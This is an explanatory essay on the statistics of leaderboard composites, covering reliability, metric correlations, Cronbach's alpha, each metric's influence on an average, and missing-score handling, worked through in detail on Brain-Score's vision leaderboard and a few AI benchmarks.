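You can estimate a metric's reliability by splitting the test images into two random halves, scoring every model on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. Half a test is less reliable than the whole, so you then convert the correlation r to 2r/(1 + r). For example, a correlation of .60 between the halves gives a reliability of .75 for the full test.

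A metric's reliability depends on how much the models' scores differ, as well as on measurement error. The 25 networks' V4 scores had a standard deviation of .013. If fresh images would typically shift a network's V4 score by .005, the reliability would be about .86. If they would shift it by .010, the reliability would be only .45, and even a metric with no measurement error could not correlate with V4 above .67. So the near-zero correlation between V4 and behaviour might mean that they capture different things, or that the V4 scores are too close together to rank these networks. The 2018 paper doesn't give the split-half figures needed to tell which.

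You can also leave out parts of the test and see how the correlation changes. When *RehearsalBench* left out two cases about US banks, its correlation fell from .92 to .73.

Correcting for noise helps you tell whether two metrics measure the same thing, but the leaderboard averages the noisy scores. If two metrics agree only after correction, the published ranking still depends on how you weight them.

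### Shared data and related models

Metrics that use the same data can look more alike than they are, because their errors are correlated. If a set of images happens to suit one network, that network scores higher on every metric computed from those images. Ahlert and colleagues found that Brain-Score's behavioural metrics correlated strongly, especially those built on a single dataset. Some of that correlation is probably real agreement, and some probably comes from sharing a dataset. You can separate the two effects by computing one metric on half the images and the other metric on the other half, so that they no longer share the same errors. If that isn't possible, you can treat all the metrics from one dataset as a single metric.

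The models may be related too. Of the 42 in Ahlert and colleagues' smaller comparison, 25 were variants from three families: 13 versions of MobileNetV2, 6 of BiT-S and 6 of an EfficientNet trained with a method called AdvProp. A significance test treats all 42 as independent evidence. With 20 models, a correlation of .30 between two metrics has a p-value of about .20. If each model were included five times, making 100, the correlation would still be .30 but the p-value would fall to about .002, with no new evidence. The Bonferroni correction can't fix this because it adjusts for the number of metrics, not the number of independent models.

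Models with different names can also be alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that pairs of language models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing.

You can keep one model from each family, or average each family first, and see whether the correlations hold. You can also resample whole families when calculating a confidence interval. Linguists face the same problem with languages that share an ancestor, and *Computational Typology* (2025) describes how they use a family tree to model the relationships directly. A family tree is harder to get for AI models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tests PhyloLM, a method that infers the tree from the first few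 characters of models' replies to a fixed set of prompts. The study also has its own measure of how closely models are related, which orders pairs of models differently from PhyloLM. For the vision networks on Brain-Score, grouping models by architecture name is a decent start.

### From pairs to the whole set

A matrix of 1,275 correlations is hard to take in, so researchers often summarise it, for example with principal component analysis. This method standardises the metrics and finds the weighted sum of them that varies most across models. It then finds the next one, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each of these sums is called a principal component, which is different from a component of a composite score. Each has an eigenvalue, the amount of variation it accounts for, in units of one standardised metric's variance. The eigenvalues of k metrics therefore add up to k. If the metrics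 were all uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1, and if they were all perfectly correlated, the first would be k and the rest zero.

For V4, IT and behaviour over the 25 networks, the eigenvalues are 1.55, 1.00 and .45. The first principal component covers 52% of the variation and is almost entirely IT and behaviour together, while the second is almost entirely V4. Over the 21 better networks, the first eigenvalue is 1.38, or 46% of the variation, but V4 now has the opposite sign from the other two metrics. Networks that score high on this component have good IT and behaviour scores and poor V4 scores, so it measures a trade-off rather than brain-likeness. The signs therefore need to be checked before the first principal component is interpreted as a common trait.

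Cronbach's alpha reduces the whole set to a single number. It compares the variance of the total score with the variances of its parts:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the metrics' variances / variance of their sum)

If the metrics move together, the variance of their sum is much larger than the sum of their variances, and alpha approaches 1. For the three metrics of 2018, the variances add up to .00351 and the variance of the sum is .00453, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − .00351/.00453) = .34. Among the 21 better networks, alpha is −.21. Alpha is negative when the parts of a sum, on average, move in opposite directions (Sijtsma, 2009, *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha*).

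If you standardise the metrics first, alpha depends only on their number and their average correlation r̄:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

This is the same expression that gave the trait's share of an average's variance in reflective measurement. For the 25 networks, this standardised version gives .43. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, advises using it only if you add up standardised scores. Brain-Score averaged raw scores, so .34 is the relevant figure.

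An alpha above .70 does not prove that measures belong together, though many researchers treat it as proof. One reason is that alpha rises with the number of measures. Cortina notes that three measures need an average correlation of .57 to reach .80, but ten need only .28. Ahlert and colleagues found an average correlation of .198 across 69 metrics, which gives an alpha of .94 if you average the models' ranks. An average of 69 weakly related metrics can be quite reliable, meaning that another 69 of the same mixture would give similar results, and still rank models differently from most of the metrics in it.

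Alpha also doesn't reflect the pattern of the correlations, because it uses only their average. Cortina gives two sets of four measures. In one, every pair correlates .30. In the other, the measures form two pairs that correlate .70 within each pair and .10 across pairs. The average correlation is .30 in both sets, so alpha is .63 for both. Principal components analysis distinguishes them by the second eigenvalue, which is .7 for the uniform set and 1.5 for the set with two pairs. The first eigenvalue is 1.9 for both.

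A low alpha doesn't rule out a single dimension either. In one of Sijtsma's examples, six measures depend on one common factor but correlate only .04 with one another, and alpha is .20. Cortina would still use alpha to judge how strong a dimension is, once other methods have shown that there is only one. Sijtsma argues that alpha doesn't measure internal consistency at all. The disagreement hardly matters for a leaderboard, since both recommend examining the whole structure of the metrics first.

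### There is no magic threshold

There is no agreed correlation above which averaging is valid. Perlitz and colleagues found published studies using .7 and .8 as thresholds for high agreement, one for rank correlations only and the other for both rank and score correlations. They call fixed thresholds misleading and suggest a relative one, under which a benchmark agrees with the reference if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average correlation of other benchmarks with the same reference. This test is good for finding outliers, but if the correlations follow a bell curve, about 84% of benchmarks will pass however poorly they all agree.

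No correlation threshold, fixed or relative, can make an average valid. Two metrics can correlate at .9 because the sample includes a few very weak models, and uncorrelated metrics can still belong in the same average, like those for the firm's summaries and coding tasks. Sijtsma (2015) argues similarly that whether the items in a psychological test should agree depends on the theory of what the test measures.

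You can test directly how much the ranking depends on the weights by recomputing the average with a range of reasonable weights and counting how many pairs of models change places, using the models that readers are likely to choose between. If hardly any pairs do, a correlation of .5 between the metrics is not a reason to avoid averaging them, but even a correlation of .8 is weak support for the average if the top five models change order with every set of weights.

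## How can you test whether the score distributions are comparable, and which metric drives the average?

Unlike rank correlations, an average depends on how far apart the scores are. If models differ by .20 on one metric and by .02 on another, the first will mostly determine their order, even if the metrics are weighted equally. You can check for this by comparing the metrics' distributions, then calculating how much of the variation in the average is associated with each metric.

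### Comparing the distributions

Use the scores in the form in which the leaderboard averages them, after any correction for noise ceilings. For the 25 Brain-Score networks of 2018, that means the raw scores:

| | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Middle half of networks | Lowest and highest | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | .649 | .650 | .013 | .644 to .655 | .613, .672 | −0.5 |
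| IT | .584 | .589 | .016 | .575 to .593 | .542, .606 | −1.0 |
| Behaviour | .339 | .361 | .056 | .338 to .377 | .180, .389 | −1.7 |

The means differ a lot, but that has no effect on the ranking as long as every model has every score.

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and is calculated as the average of the cubed z-scores. It is zero for a symmetrical distribution and negative for one with a long tail of low scores. The behaviour scores have such a tail, which also pulls their mean below their median. Four networks (AlexNet, the best BaseNet and the two SqueezeNets) account for 78% of the variance in behaviour scores. Without them, the standard deviation falls from .056 to .018, not far above the .014 for V4 scores among the same 21 networks.

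For outliers in country indices, the European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises plotting each indicator first. It then suggests considering treatment if the skewness is beyond ±2 and the kurtosis above 3.5, or if the kurtosis is above 10. Kurtosis is the average of the z-scores' fourth powers, so extreme scores in either direction raise it. The behavioural scores have a skewness of −1.7 and a kurtosis of 4.8, so they pass. But the four low scores inflate the standard deviation, which makes their own z-scores less extreme, so a rule designed to find one or two outliers can easily miss them.

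The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary. The Global Innovation Index, a country ranking by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, raised its skewness limit from 2 to 2.25 in 2017 (WIPO, *Global Innovation Index 2022*, 2022). A check on skewness alone can also miss outliers, because extreme values on opposite sides cancel in the skewness but not in the kurtosis. WIPO (2018) describes a foreign investment indicator, with Malta as an outlier, that had a skewness of only −0.75 but a kurtosis of 28.16.

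The usual treatment for outliers is winsorising, which replaces an outlier with the next highest or lowest score. For the behavioural metric, this would raise SqueezeNet 1.0 from .180 to .201 and change almost nothing. Winsorising is also questionable on a leaderboard, where a very low score is usually a real result. Calculating everything with and without the outliers is more informative than altering them.

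A density plot shows most of this at a glance. It replaces each model's score with a small bump and adds the bumps up, giving a smooth curve that is high where many models score. Plotting all the metrics on one axis shows how their spreads compare, and then plotting the z-scores shows how their shapes compare. On the first plot, V4 would be a narrow peak around .65, and behaviour a lower, wider hump around .36 with a tail down to .18. With 25 models, bumps that are set too wide can hide the tail completely, so it helps to mark the individual scores under the curve.

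### Floors and ceilings

If a test is so easy that most models score near the maximum, or so hard that most score near zero, the scores bunch up and the metric has less influence on the average. The ceiling on an easy test is different from a noise ceiling. The 2018 networks scored at most .672 on V4, well below the noise ceiling of .892, so their scores were close together for some reason other than a lack of room to improve.

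In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) found that language models' scores cluster near the top on easy benchmarks and near the bottom on hard ones. One of the transformations they tested is the logit, log(s / (100 − s)) for a score of s per cent, which stretches both ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 51% adds .04 to the logit, while going from 98% to 99% adds .70. That makes sense if you care about errors, since going from 98% to 99% halves them. But it also stretches the noise, because on a test with 100 questions, a single question can add that .70.

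Floors can cause the opposite problem when the formula isn't a plain mean. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-fficiency, a test of how much AI agents can speed up software, which combines results from 498 tasks with a harmonic mean. Each task enters the formula as one divided by its speed-up, so tasks where the agent made the code slower count for more. In Claude Opus 4.5's submission, one task had a speed-up of 0.00134, which entered the formula as about 746 and carried 33.6% of the total weight. A serious slowdown should perhaps lower the score a lot, but this score depends heavily on a single task.

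### Where the variation in an average comes from

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. For a composite C = w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ, it is

Var(C) = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of metric i, rᵢⱼ is the Pearson correlation between metrics i and j, and the second sum runs over every pair. The product rᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ is the pair's covariance. So the average varies partly because each metric varies, and partly because the metrics rise and fall together.

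The influence of a metric is its squared correlation with the composite, which works out as

influenceᵢ = (Σⱼ wⱼrᵢⱼσⱼ)² / Var(C)

where the sum includes metric i itself, with rᵢᵢ = 1. If the metrics are uncorrelated, this reduces to wᵢ²σᵢ² / Var(C). With equal weights, a metric with four times the spread of another then has sixteen times the influence.

For the 25 networks, the variances in millionths are 181 for V4, 243 for IT and 3,086 for behaviour. The covariances, in the same units, are 2 for V4 and IT, 38 for V4 and behaviour, and 472 for IT and behaviour. The weights are all 1/3 and cancel, so you can work with the sum of the three scores. Its variance is 3,510 + 2 × 512 = 4,534. Behaviour's covariance with the sum is 3,086 + 38 + 472 = 3,596, so its influence is 3,596² / (3,086 × 4,534) = .92. The same calculation gives .47 for IT and .06 for V4.

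| | Nominal weight | Influence | Share of variance | Part not due to other metrics | Influence after dividing by ceilings | Influence, 21 better networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | .33 | .06 | .05 | .04 | .03 | .11 |
| IT | .33 | .47 | .16 | .04 | .41 | .40 |
| Behaviour | .33 | .92 | .79 | .48 | .97 | .44 |

Schrimpf and colleagues weighted the three metrics equally, but behaviour almost determines the composite and V4 hardly affects it. Ahlert and colleagues used the same measure on the later platform and got 95.25% for the behavioural score and 33.33% for the neural score.

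The influences add up to 1.45 because IT and behaviour correlate, and each one's influence includes the variation they share. The third column avoids this by dividing each metric's covariance with the sum by the variance of the sum, such as 3,596 / 4,534 = .79. Psychologists call these shares effective weights. They add up to 1, but a share can be negative if a metric correlates negatively with the others, so it is not always a proportion of the variance.

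The fourth column uses a method from *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017). You regress one metric on all the others, then calculate the squared correlation between the residuals and the composite. For IT this gives .04, so nearly all of its .47 comes from its correlation with behaviour. The previous section showed that this correlation comes from the two SqueezeNets.

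Dividing the scores by their noise ceilings makes the imbalance worse. Behaviour has the lowest ceiling, .497, so the division roughly doubles its spread, while V4's spread grows by only 12%. If the behavioural formula already corrects for noise, only the neural scores need dividing, and the influences are .07, .50 and .90, which is not much better.

The last column leaves out the four networks with the lowest behavioural scores. Behaviour's influence falls to .44 and IT's stays at .40, so the two are fairly balanced among the remaining networks, although V4's is still only .11. A metric's influence therefore depends on which models are included, and you should calculate it for the models your readers want to compare.

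You can also leave out one metric at a time and see how much the composite changes. Over the 25 networks, the average of the remaining two metrics correlates .98 with the original composite when either V4 or IT is left out, but .67 when behaviour is left out.

*FinTrace* (2026), a test of how well language models use software tools for financial tasks, ranked 13 models by the plain mean of nine metrics, then dropped one metric at a time. In the worst case, Kendall's tau with the published ranking was .974, because one pair of models out of 78 changed places. That is reassuring, but the test gets easier to pass as the number of metrics grows. If five metrics measure nearly the same thing, you can drop any one of them and the other four will still dominate the ranking. *FinTrace* therefore also gave equal weight to its two families of metrics, one calculated by a program and the other scored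 by a language model. Again, only one pair swapped, in the middle of the table.

### Equal spreads don't guarantee equal influence

Suppose you standardise two metrics, so that both have a standard deviation of 1, and average them. The variance of the mean is (1 + 1 + 2r) / 4 = (1 + r)/2. The covariance of either metric with the mean is also (1 + r)/2. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the variance of the mean gives

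influence = (1 + r)/2

for both metrics. If they are uncorrelated, each accounts for half of the variation in the average. At r = .54, the correlation of IT and behaviour over the 25 networks, each accounts for 77%, and at r = −.5 for only 25%. If k standardised metrics all correlate r with one another, each has an influence of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With ten metrics and r = .2 that is .28, so a low influence can simply mean that the average contains many weakly related metrics. The differences between the influences tell you whether one metric dominates.

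With three or more metrics, correlations can make the influences unequal even when the spreads are the same. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who rates academics by the plain average of publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, the influences are .78, .016 and .016. Standardising the scores would make the influences equal if the three were still uncorrelated. But if teaching and administration correlate with each other at .7, they each have an influence of .66 after standardising, and publications only .23. Standardising the three Brain-Score metrics would similarly give influences of .27 for V4, .57 for IT and .60 for behaviour.

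Paruolo and colleagues then measured influence in six real indices. They defined an indicator's influence as the share of the index's variance that you would expect to remove by holding that indicator fixed. This is a version of the squared correlation that also works when the relationship is curved. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the nominal weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for life expectancy and income, but all four indicators had an influence of about .8. They correlated so strongly that the paper called the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components each had a weight of two sevenths, but fixing one would have removed 67% of the variance and fixing the other only 9%, because some of the components correlated negatively.

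### Should influence match the weights?

An average can be fair even when a metric's influence differs from its weight. In the example of the firm with 1,000 tasks, coding can have far more influence than its weight of 0.4, and the average is still fair because the weights come from the workload.

This defence doesn't apply to Brain-Score, because its metrics share no unit and no workload sets their weights. The three metrics could then count equally only by having equal effects on the ranking, and they clearly don't. Paruolo and colleagues point out that readers usually take weights to mean importance in this sense anyway.

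You can instead decide how much influence each metric should have, and work backwards to the weights. From the formula above, if tᵢ is the target for metric i, the weights have to satisfy

Σⱼ wⱼrᵢⱼσⱼ = c√tᵢ

for every metric i, where c is a constant chosen so that the weights add up to 1. These are k linear equations with k unknowns. As long as no metric is an exact weighted sum of the others, there is one solution. For equal influence in the 2018 table, the weights come out as 57% for V4, 34% for IT and 8% for behaviour, and each metric then has an influence of .45.

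These weights have two problems. First, they depend on which models are in the table. Without the four weak networks, the weights for the other 21 would be 42%, 28% and 30%, more than tripling behaviour's weight. Second, V4 gets the largest weight because its scores hardly differ, and if much of that small difference is measurement error, the new average favours models that scored well by chance.

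The solution can also include negative weights, which would take points away from a model for doing better. Paruolo and colleagues solved for weights that would make each indicator's influence proportional to its stated weight in five indices, and only one of them had a solution with all positive weights. Becker and colleagues searched for weights numerically, which allows for curved relationships, and also ran into negative weights. For example, the Resource Governance Index rates how openly 58 countries manage their oil, gas and mining. Its developers wanted one of its four components, reporting practices, to count twice as much as each of the others. The weights that achieve this are .12, 1.30, −.46 and .05. When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting practices because the other three components correlated so closely with it.

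Adjusting the weights worked much better for the Water Retention Index, which rates how well European landscapes hold water. Its five indicators are only weakly correlated, and weights between .10 and .29 gave them equal influence. So the method works best for weakly correlated metrics, but averaging is also hardest to justify for those metrics.

Becker and colleagues advise against applying the calculated weights blindly, and recommend using them to see how far the current weights are from the target. The Global Innovation Index has used a simpler scheme since 2012, giving each indicator a weight of either 0.5 or 1. WIPO calls these weights "scaling coefficients" rather than statements of importance.

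### Missing scores

When some models lack scores on some metrics, differences between the metrics' means can decide the ranking, though they don't affect it in a complete table. The distribution checks should therefore cover how the leaderboard handles missing scores.

**Counting a missing score as zero** would put DenseNet-169, the top network of 2018, in last place if it had no V4 score, with an average of (0 + .606 + .378)/3 = .328. If three of the 25 networks had a zero on V4, the metric's standard deviation would rise from .013 to about .21. V4 would go from having almost no influence on the average to having most of the influence, but only by separating the networks that had submitted a score from those that hadn't.

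Averaging whichever scores are available favours models that are missing scores on the hard tests. SqueezeNet 1.0 has the lowest composite of the 25 models, but without its behavioural score its average would be (.641 + .542)/2 = .592, and it would rank first. DenseNet-169 without its V4 score would average .492 and rank 22nd. This happens because the metrics have different means, with typical scores of .65 on V4 and .34 on behaviour. Subtracting each metric's mean before averaging fixes most of the problem. SqueezeNet 1.0 would then rank 22nd, which is still three places too high because its other two scores don't reflect how badly it does on behaviour.

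**Restricting the comparison to shared scores.** You can drop the models with missing scores or the tests that some models lack. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a test of search systems, ranks only models that have results for every task in the selected range. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 language models by how repetitive their writing is, averages the available data but also rescored the models on only the scenarios that all 18 had completed. Just 1.15% of its outputs were missing, but they were concentrated in three models, one of which lacked six of the 27 workplace-chat scenarios entirely. Seven models changed places after the rescoring, all in the middle of the table and within their published margins of error, so the gaps affected exact ranks but otherwise did little harm.

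The simplest way to fill in a missing score is to use a stand-in. *TabArena* (2025), which ranks machine learning methods on tables of data, does this when a method can't run on a dataset, using the score of a random forest, a standard older technique, with default settings. This can give otherwise good methods very low outlier scores, and *TabArena* reports that some of its other summary measures, which are less affected by such outliers, rank the methods differently.

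Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, fill in missing ranks instead of missing scores. Suppose A beats B on a task and nobody has tested C. Three full orders fit this result, with C first, second or third. C beats A in one of the three and B in two, so the method counts 1/3 and 2/3 as C's results against A and B. C's average rank is in the middle, so a missing result alone can't put a model at the top or bottom, but it slightly lowers a strong model's standing and raises a weak one's.

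Himmi and colleagues tested the method by deleting scores at random from real benchmarks and comparing the new ranking with the one from the full table. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was more than .10 higher than with the average of available scores, and the gains were clearest when 5% to 40% of the scores were missing. Each method was compared with its own full ranking, so the test measures how stable each method is, not whether either full ranking is right.

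Random deletion is also the easy case. *Step 3 (Part II): Missing data* (Domínguez-Torreiro, 2019), a training course for index builders, distinguishes three kinds of missing scores. Some are missing completely at random. Others are missing for reasons explained by something else you have recorded, such as the model's release date. In the third kind, whether a score is missing depends on the score itself, as when a company doesn't publish a poor result. No method can correct for this third kind using only the scores in the table, and leaving the gap visible may be the best option.

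More elaborate methods predict each missing score from the pattern of the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public results for 188 language models on 316 benchmarks and found only 7.6% of the cells filled. Dropping the emptiest rows and columns left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Their method combines each model's general level, each benchmark's difficulty and two further factors. When they hid known scores, the typical error was 4.6 points out of 100, and the completed table kept 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order on a given benchmark, allowing for a margin of five points. That is accurate enough to decide which tests are worth running, but not to rank two models that are a point apart. The estimates are also smoother than real scores, so influences calculated from a completed table will make the metrics look more closely related than they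 are. The checks should therefore use only measured scores.

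## What did the checks find for Brain-Score?

In 2024, Ahlert and colleagues ran most of these checks on Brain-Score's vision leaderboard, using raw data from Martin Schrimpf. They correlated the metrics using only models with complete scores. For the metrics in the overall score, that left 88 of the 241 models.

They also used two metrics from outside Brain-Score, both built on human data. For odd-one-out similarity, people look at three pictures and pick the one that fits least, and a network scores well if it predicts their choices. For attention map similarity, crowd-workers mark the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object, and a network scores well if it relies on the same parts. Ahlert and colleagues had to run the networks on these two metrics themselves, so this comparison covers only 42 publicly available networks.

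### The metrics agree very little on average

Across 80 models and 69 metrics, the average correlation between two metrics was .198. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two metrics with that correlation put about 57% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

That average is one of four. The others come from the paper's appendix and from an earlier abstract that Ahlert and colleagues wrote for the same workshop:

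| | Models | Metrics | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier abstract | 95 | 51 | .161 |
| Appendix, Brain-Score metrics only | 80 | 9 | .17 |
| Final abstract | 80 | 69 | .198 |
| Comparison with the two outside metrics | 42 | 11 | .21 |

The count of 11 metrics follows from the corrected significance threshold of .0009, which implies 55 pairs. Removing the two outside metrics leaves 9. All four averages are low, but both the models and the metrics change from row to row, so you can't tell from these figures which of them moves the average.

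The average correlation between Brain-Score's metrics is .198, but metrics within some groups correlate much more strongly than the rest. The behavioural metrics form one such group, and several of them share a dataset built by Robert Geirhos, one of the paper's authors, and his colleagues. V4 metrics agree better with each other than with the rest, and so do IT metrics and two groups within V1. But the neural metrics agree much less among themselves than the behavioural ones do, and some pairs of metrics correlate negatively.

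The developers chose to allow this kind of overlap. Schrimpf and colleagues wrote in 2020 that several benchmarks could come from the same experiment, each using a different formula or a different part of the data. This is useful for seeing exactly where a model fails, but ten metrics from one dataset mostly repeat one another in an average.

Of the two outside metrics, odd-one-out similarity correlated more with the V1 metrics than with the other behavioural metrics or with IT, which is surprising because it depends on people's judgements. Attention map similarity didn't correlate significantly with anything. I wouldn't rely much on either result, because with only 42 networks most correlations failed the significance test. Ahlert and colleagues list this among their limitations, and add that they could not be sure they had matched every network to the exact version on the leaderboard. A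 mismatch would compare the scores of two different networks, which pulls the correlation towards zero.

Their conclusion that human-likeness has several dimensions depends on the metrics being sound, and they didn't estimate how reliable each metric is. If every metric had a reliability of .5, an observed average correlation of .198 would correspond to about .40 without measurement noise. So the low average is good evidence that the metrics rank models differently, but weaker evidence that they measure different things.

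### Behaviour decides the ranking

Ahlert and colleagues report that Brain-Score's behavioural half has an influence of 95.25% and its neural half 33.33%. If these are squared correlations between each half and their plain mean, you can calculate from them the spreads of the two halves and the correlation between them.

The two halves add up to exactly twice the composite. So if part of the behavioural score doesn't follow the composite, the neural score must contain an equal and opposite part that cancels it. The part of a score that doesn't follow the composite has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − influence), which gives

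σ(behaviour) × √(1 − .9525) = σ(neural) × √(1 − .3333)

or .218 σ(behaviour) = .816 σ(neural). The behavioural half therefore spreads 3.75 times as widely as the neural half. The correlation between them is

r = √(.9525 × .3333) − √(.0475 × .6667) = .563 − .178 = .385

Suppose model A is two standard deviations above average on behaviour and one below on the neural half, and model B is one above on behaviour and two above on the neural half. Measured in neural standard deviations, A scores 2 × 3.75 − 1 = 6.5 above average and B scores 3.75 + 2 = 5.75 above. A ranks higher, although its neural score is below average and B's is among the best.

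The top two models on the real leaderboard, a convolutional vision transformer and a variant of ResNeXt, similarly ranked only 71st and 75th on neural scores. Ahlert and colleagues don't state whether these ranks are among all 241 models or only the 88 with complete scores. Both ranks would be in the top third of 241 models but near the bottom of 88, which would be a much more serious problem for a ranking of brain-likeness.

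Part of the gap in spread comes from the averaging itself. When you average metrics that disagree, a model's high scores on some cancel its low scores on others, so the averages end up close together. If ten metrics have equal spreads and correlate at .2 with one another, their average has about 53% of the spread of a single metric. If they correlate at .8, it has about 91%. So if ten neural metrics correlated at .2 and ten behavioural ones at .8, the behavioural average would spread 1.7 times as widely, and have more influence over the ranking, even if every single metric had the same spread.

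Within the neural half, the scores for V1, V4 and IT have very similar distributions, but V2 scores are much lower. Ahlert and colleagues suggest either that the field has made little progress on V2 or that the metric's calibration is unfair. Low V2 scores alone wouldn't change the order of the models. But too high a noise ceiling would also shrink the differences between models' V2 scores, so V2 would have less influence than the other three areas.

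### Missing scores hid part of the problem

The earlier abstract gave different influences, 81.24% for behaviour and 67.31% for the neural half. Applying the same calculation to these figures gives a spread ratio of 1.3 and a correlation of .49, so the two halves seemed far better balanced.

Missing scores probably explain much of the change, although neither version specifies which models the percentages cover. Ahlert and colleagues found that most models on the leaderboard had 50, 33, 30 or 5 non-zero scores. If missing scores count as zeros, a model that scores .40 on every metric it was tested on would have a flat average over 51 metrics of .39 with 50 scores, .26 with 33 and .04 with 5. These differences widen the spread of the neural half, and they raise the correlation between the halves if the same models lack scores on both.

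When Ahlert and colleagues compared only models with the same number of non-zero scores, behaviour accounted for even more of the variation, which is consistent with the rise from 81% to 95%. The incomplete table looked more balanced partly because its ranking reflected how many tests each model had been run on.

### Two other rankings

Ahlert and colleagues then reranked the models by standardised scores and by mean rank. The rank correlation with the default order was .92 for standardised scores and .47 for mean rank. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about one pair of models in eight changes order at .92, and about one in three at .47. They describe the changes as not dramatic, which is fair for standardising but hard to accept for mean rank.

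If the behavioural half spreads 3.75 times as widely as the other half and the two correlate .385, the plain mean and the mean of the standardised halves should correlate .93, close to the .92 that Ahlert and colleagues calculated. Because they calculated the .92 separately from the two influences, this match also supports the reconstruction above.

The .47 probably reflects both the switch from scores to ranks and a change in the nominal weights. The default order is almost the behavioural order, so averaging each model's ranks on just the two halves would give a correlation with the default of about √((1 + r)/2), where r is the rank correlation between the halves. To get .47, r would have to be about −.56, very far from .385. But Ahlert and colleagues describe ranking the models on every metric separately and then averaging all the ranks. This removes the rule that behaviour counts for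 half, because each half now counts in proportion to its number of metrics. The paper gives no figure that separates the effect of the new weights from that of using ranks.

Standardising the scores didn't stop behaviour from dominating the average either, even though two standardised halves that correlate at .385 should have an equal influence of .69 each. Ahlert and colleagues attribute this to extreme outliers in the neural scores.

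For example, suppose that 84 of the 88 models have neural scores with a standard deviation of .02, and the other four score .25 below the rest. The four outliers raise the standard deviation for the whole table to about .056. Standardising divides every neural score by .056, which leaves the 84 ordinary models with a spread of only .36. If the behavioural scores have no such outliers, their spread among the same 84 models is still about 1. If the two halves are also uncorrelated, the behavioural half has an influence of .89 among those models and the neural half has .11. The two halves have equal influence across the whole table only because the neural half separates the four very poor models from the rest.

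In the 2018 table, the outliers were in the behavioural scores, so removing the weakest networks reduced behaviour's influence. On the later platform, removing the neural outliers would probably make behaviour more dominant.

### Why neural and behavioural scores part ways

The leaderboard alone can't show why the halves behave so differently, because its models differ in design, training data and size all at once. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) avoided this problem by training more than 600 networks themselves. They used several standard designs at different sizes, and trained them on all or part of two collections of labelled photographs, with as few as one picture per category. They scored each network on five Brain-Score benchmarks, one each for V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour.

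Both kinds of score rose with the amount of computation used in training, but at different rates. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted the curves

behaviour = 1 − 1.4 C^(−.06)

neural = .48 − .55 C^(−.16)

where C is the training computation in units of 10¹³ operations. The neural curve can never exceed .48, while the behavioural one keeps rising towards 1. Putting numbers into them gives:

| Training computation (operations) | Behaviour | Neural |
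|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | .19 | .35 |
| 10¹⁸ | .30 | .39 |
| 10¹⁹ | .39 | .42 |
| 10²⁰ | .47 | .44 |

Over this range the behavioural score rises by .27 and the neural score by .08, so differences in scale alone would spread the behavioural scores about 3.3 times as widely, close to the 3.75 from the leaderboard. The match is partly luck, since the leaderboard's models differ in much more than scale and its behavioural half contains many other metrics. Still, it suggests that the imbalance arises because researchers have built networks of very different sizes, and behavioural scores rise with size much more than neural scores do.

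The rise towards 1 comes mostly from the formula. At this rate the behavioural score would reach .9 only at about 10³² operations, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested. The evidence is firmer that behavioural scores were still rising at the largest of those scales, while neural scores had almost stopped improving.

Extra computation raised the behavioural score most, followed by the scores for IT, V4, V2 and V1. Networks built entirely from convolutions, which apply the same small filter across the whole picture, had high neural scores even before training. The V1 score therefore depends more on a network's design than the behavioural score does, and less on its training.

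Behavioural scores also closely followed ImageNet accuracy. Brain-Score leaves that accuracy out of its total, but the behavioural half of the total indirectly includes much of it. A model can therefore rank higher by classifying images better, even if its neural scores stay the same.

### Do neural scores level off or fall?

Two years before, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) had reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that networks' predictions of IT neurons got worse, rather than levelling off, as their ImageNet accuracy rose. They found this trade-off among 104 networks from Brain-Score on three sets of IT recordings. They found it again when they tested 135 networks on new recordings, in which two monkeys looked at different points of each picture so that the researchers could map which parts of it made the neurons fire. A small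 network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as a much larger one with 84.9%.

These recordings have weaknesses too, because each monkey saw only 14 pictures and the electrodes were in areas that respond strongly to faces. In the same study, Linsley and colleagues also trained six networks to recognise objects while relying on the same parts of the picture as people do. These networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network in all three sets of recordings. So neural and behavioural scores don't have to diverge, at least if networks are trained on the right human data. This is hard to reconcile with Ahlert and colleagues' result that attention map similarity correlates with no other metric, since both studies used the same kind of human maps. However, a comparison of 42 networks could easily miss a real relationship, and few ordinary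 networks use pictures in the way that the six specially trained ones did.

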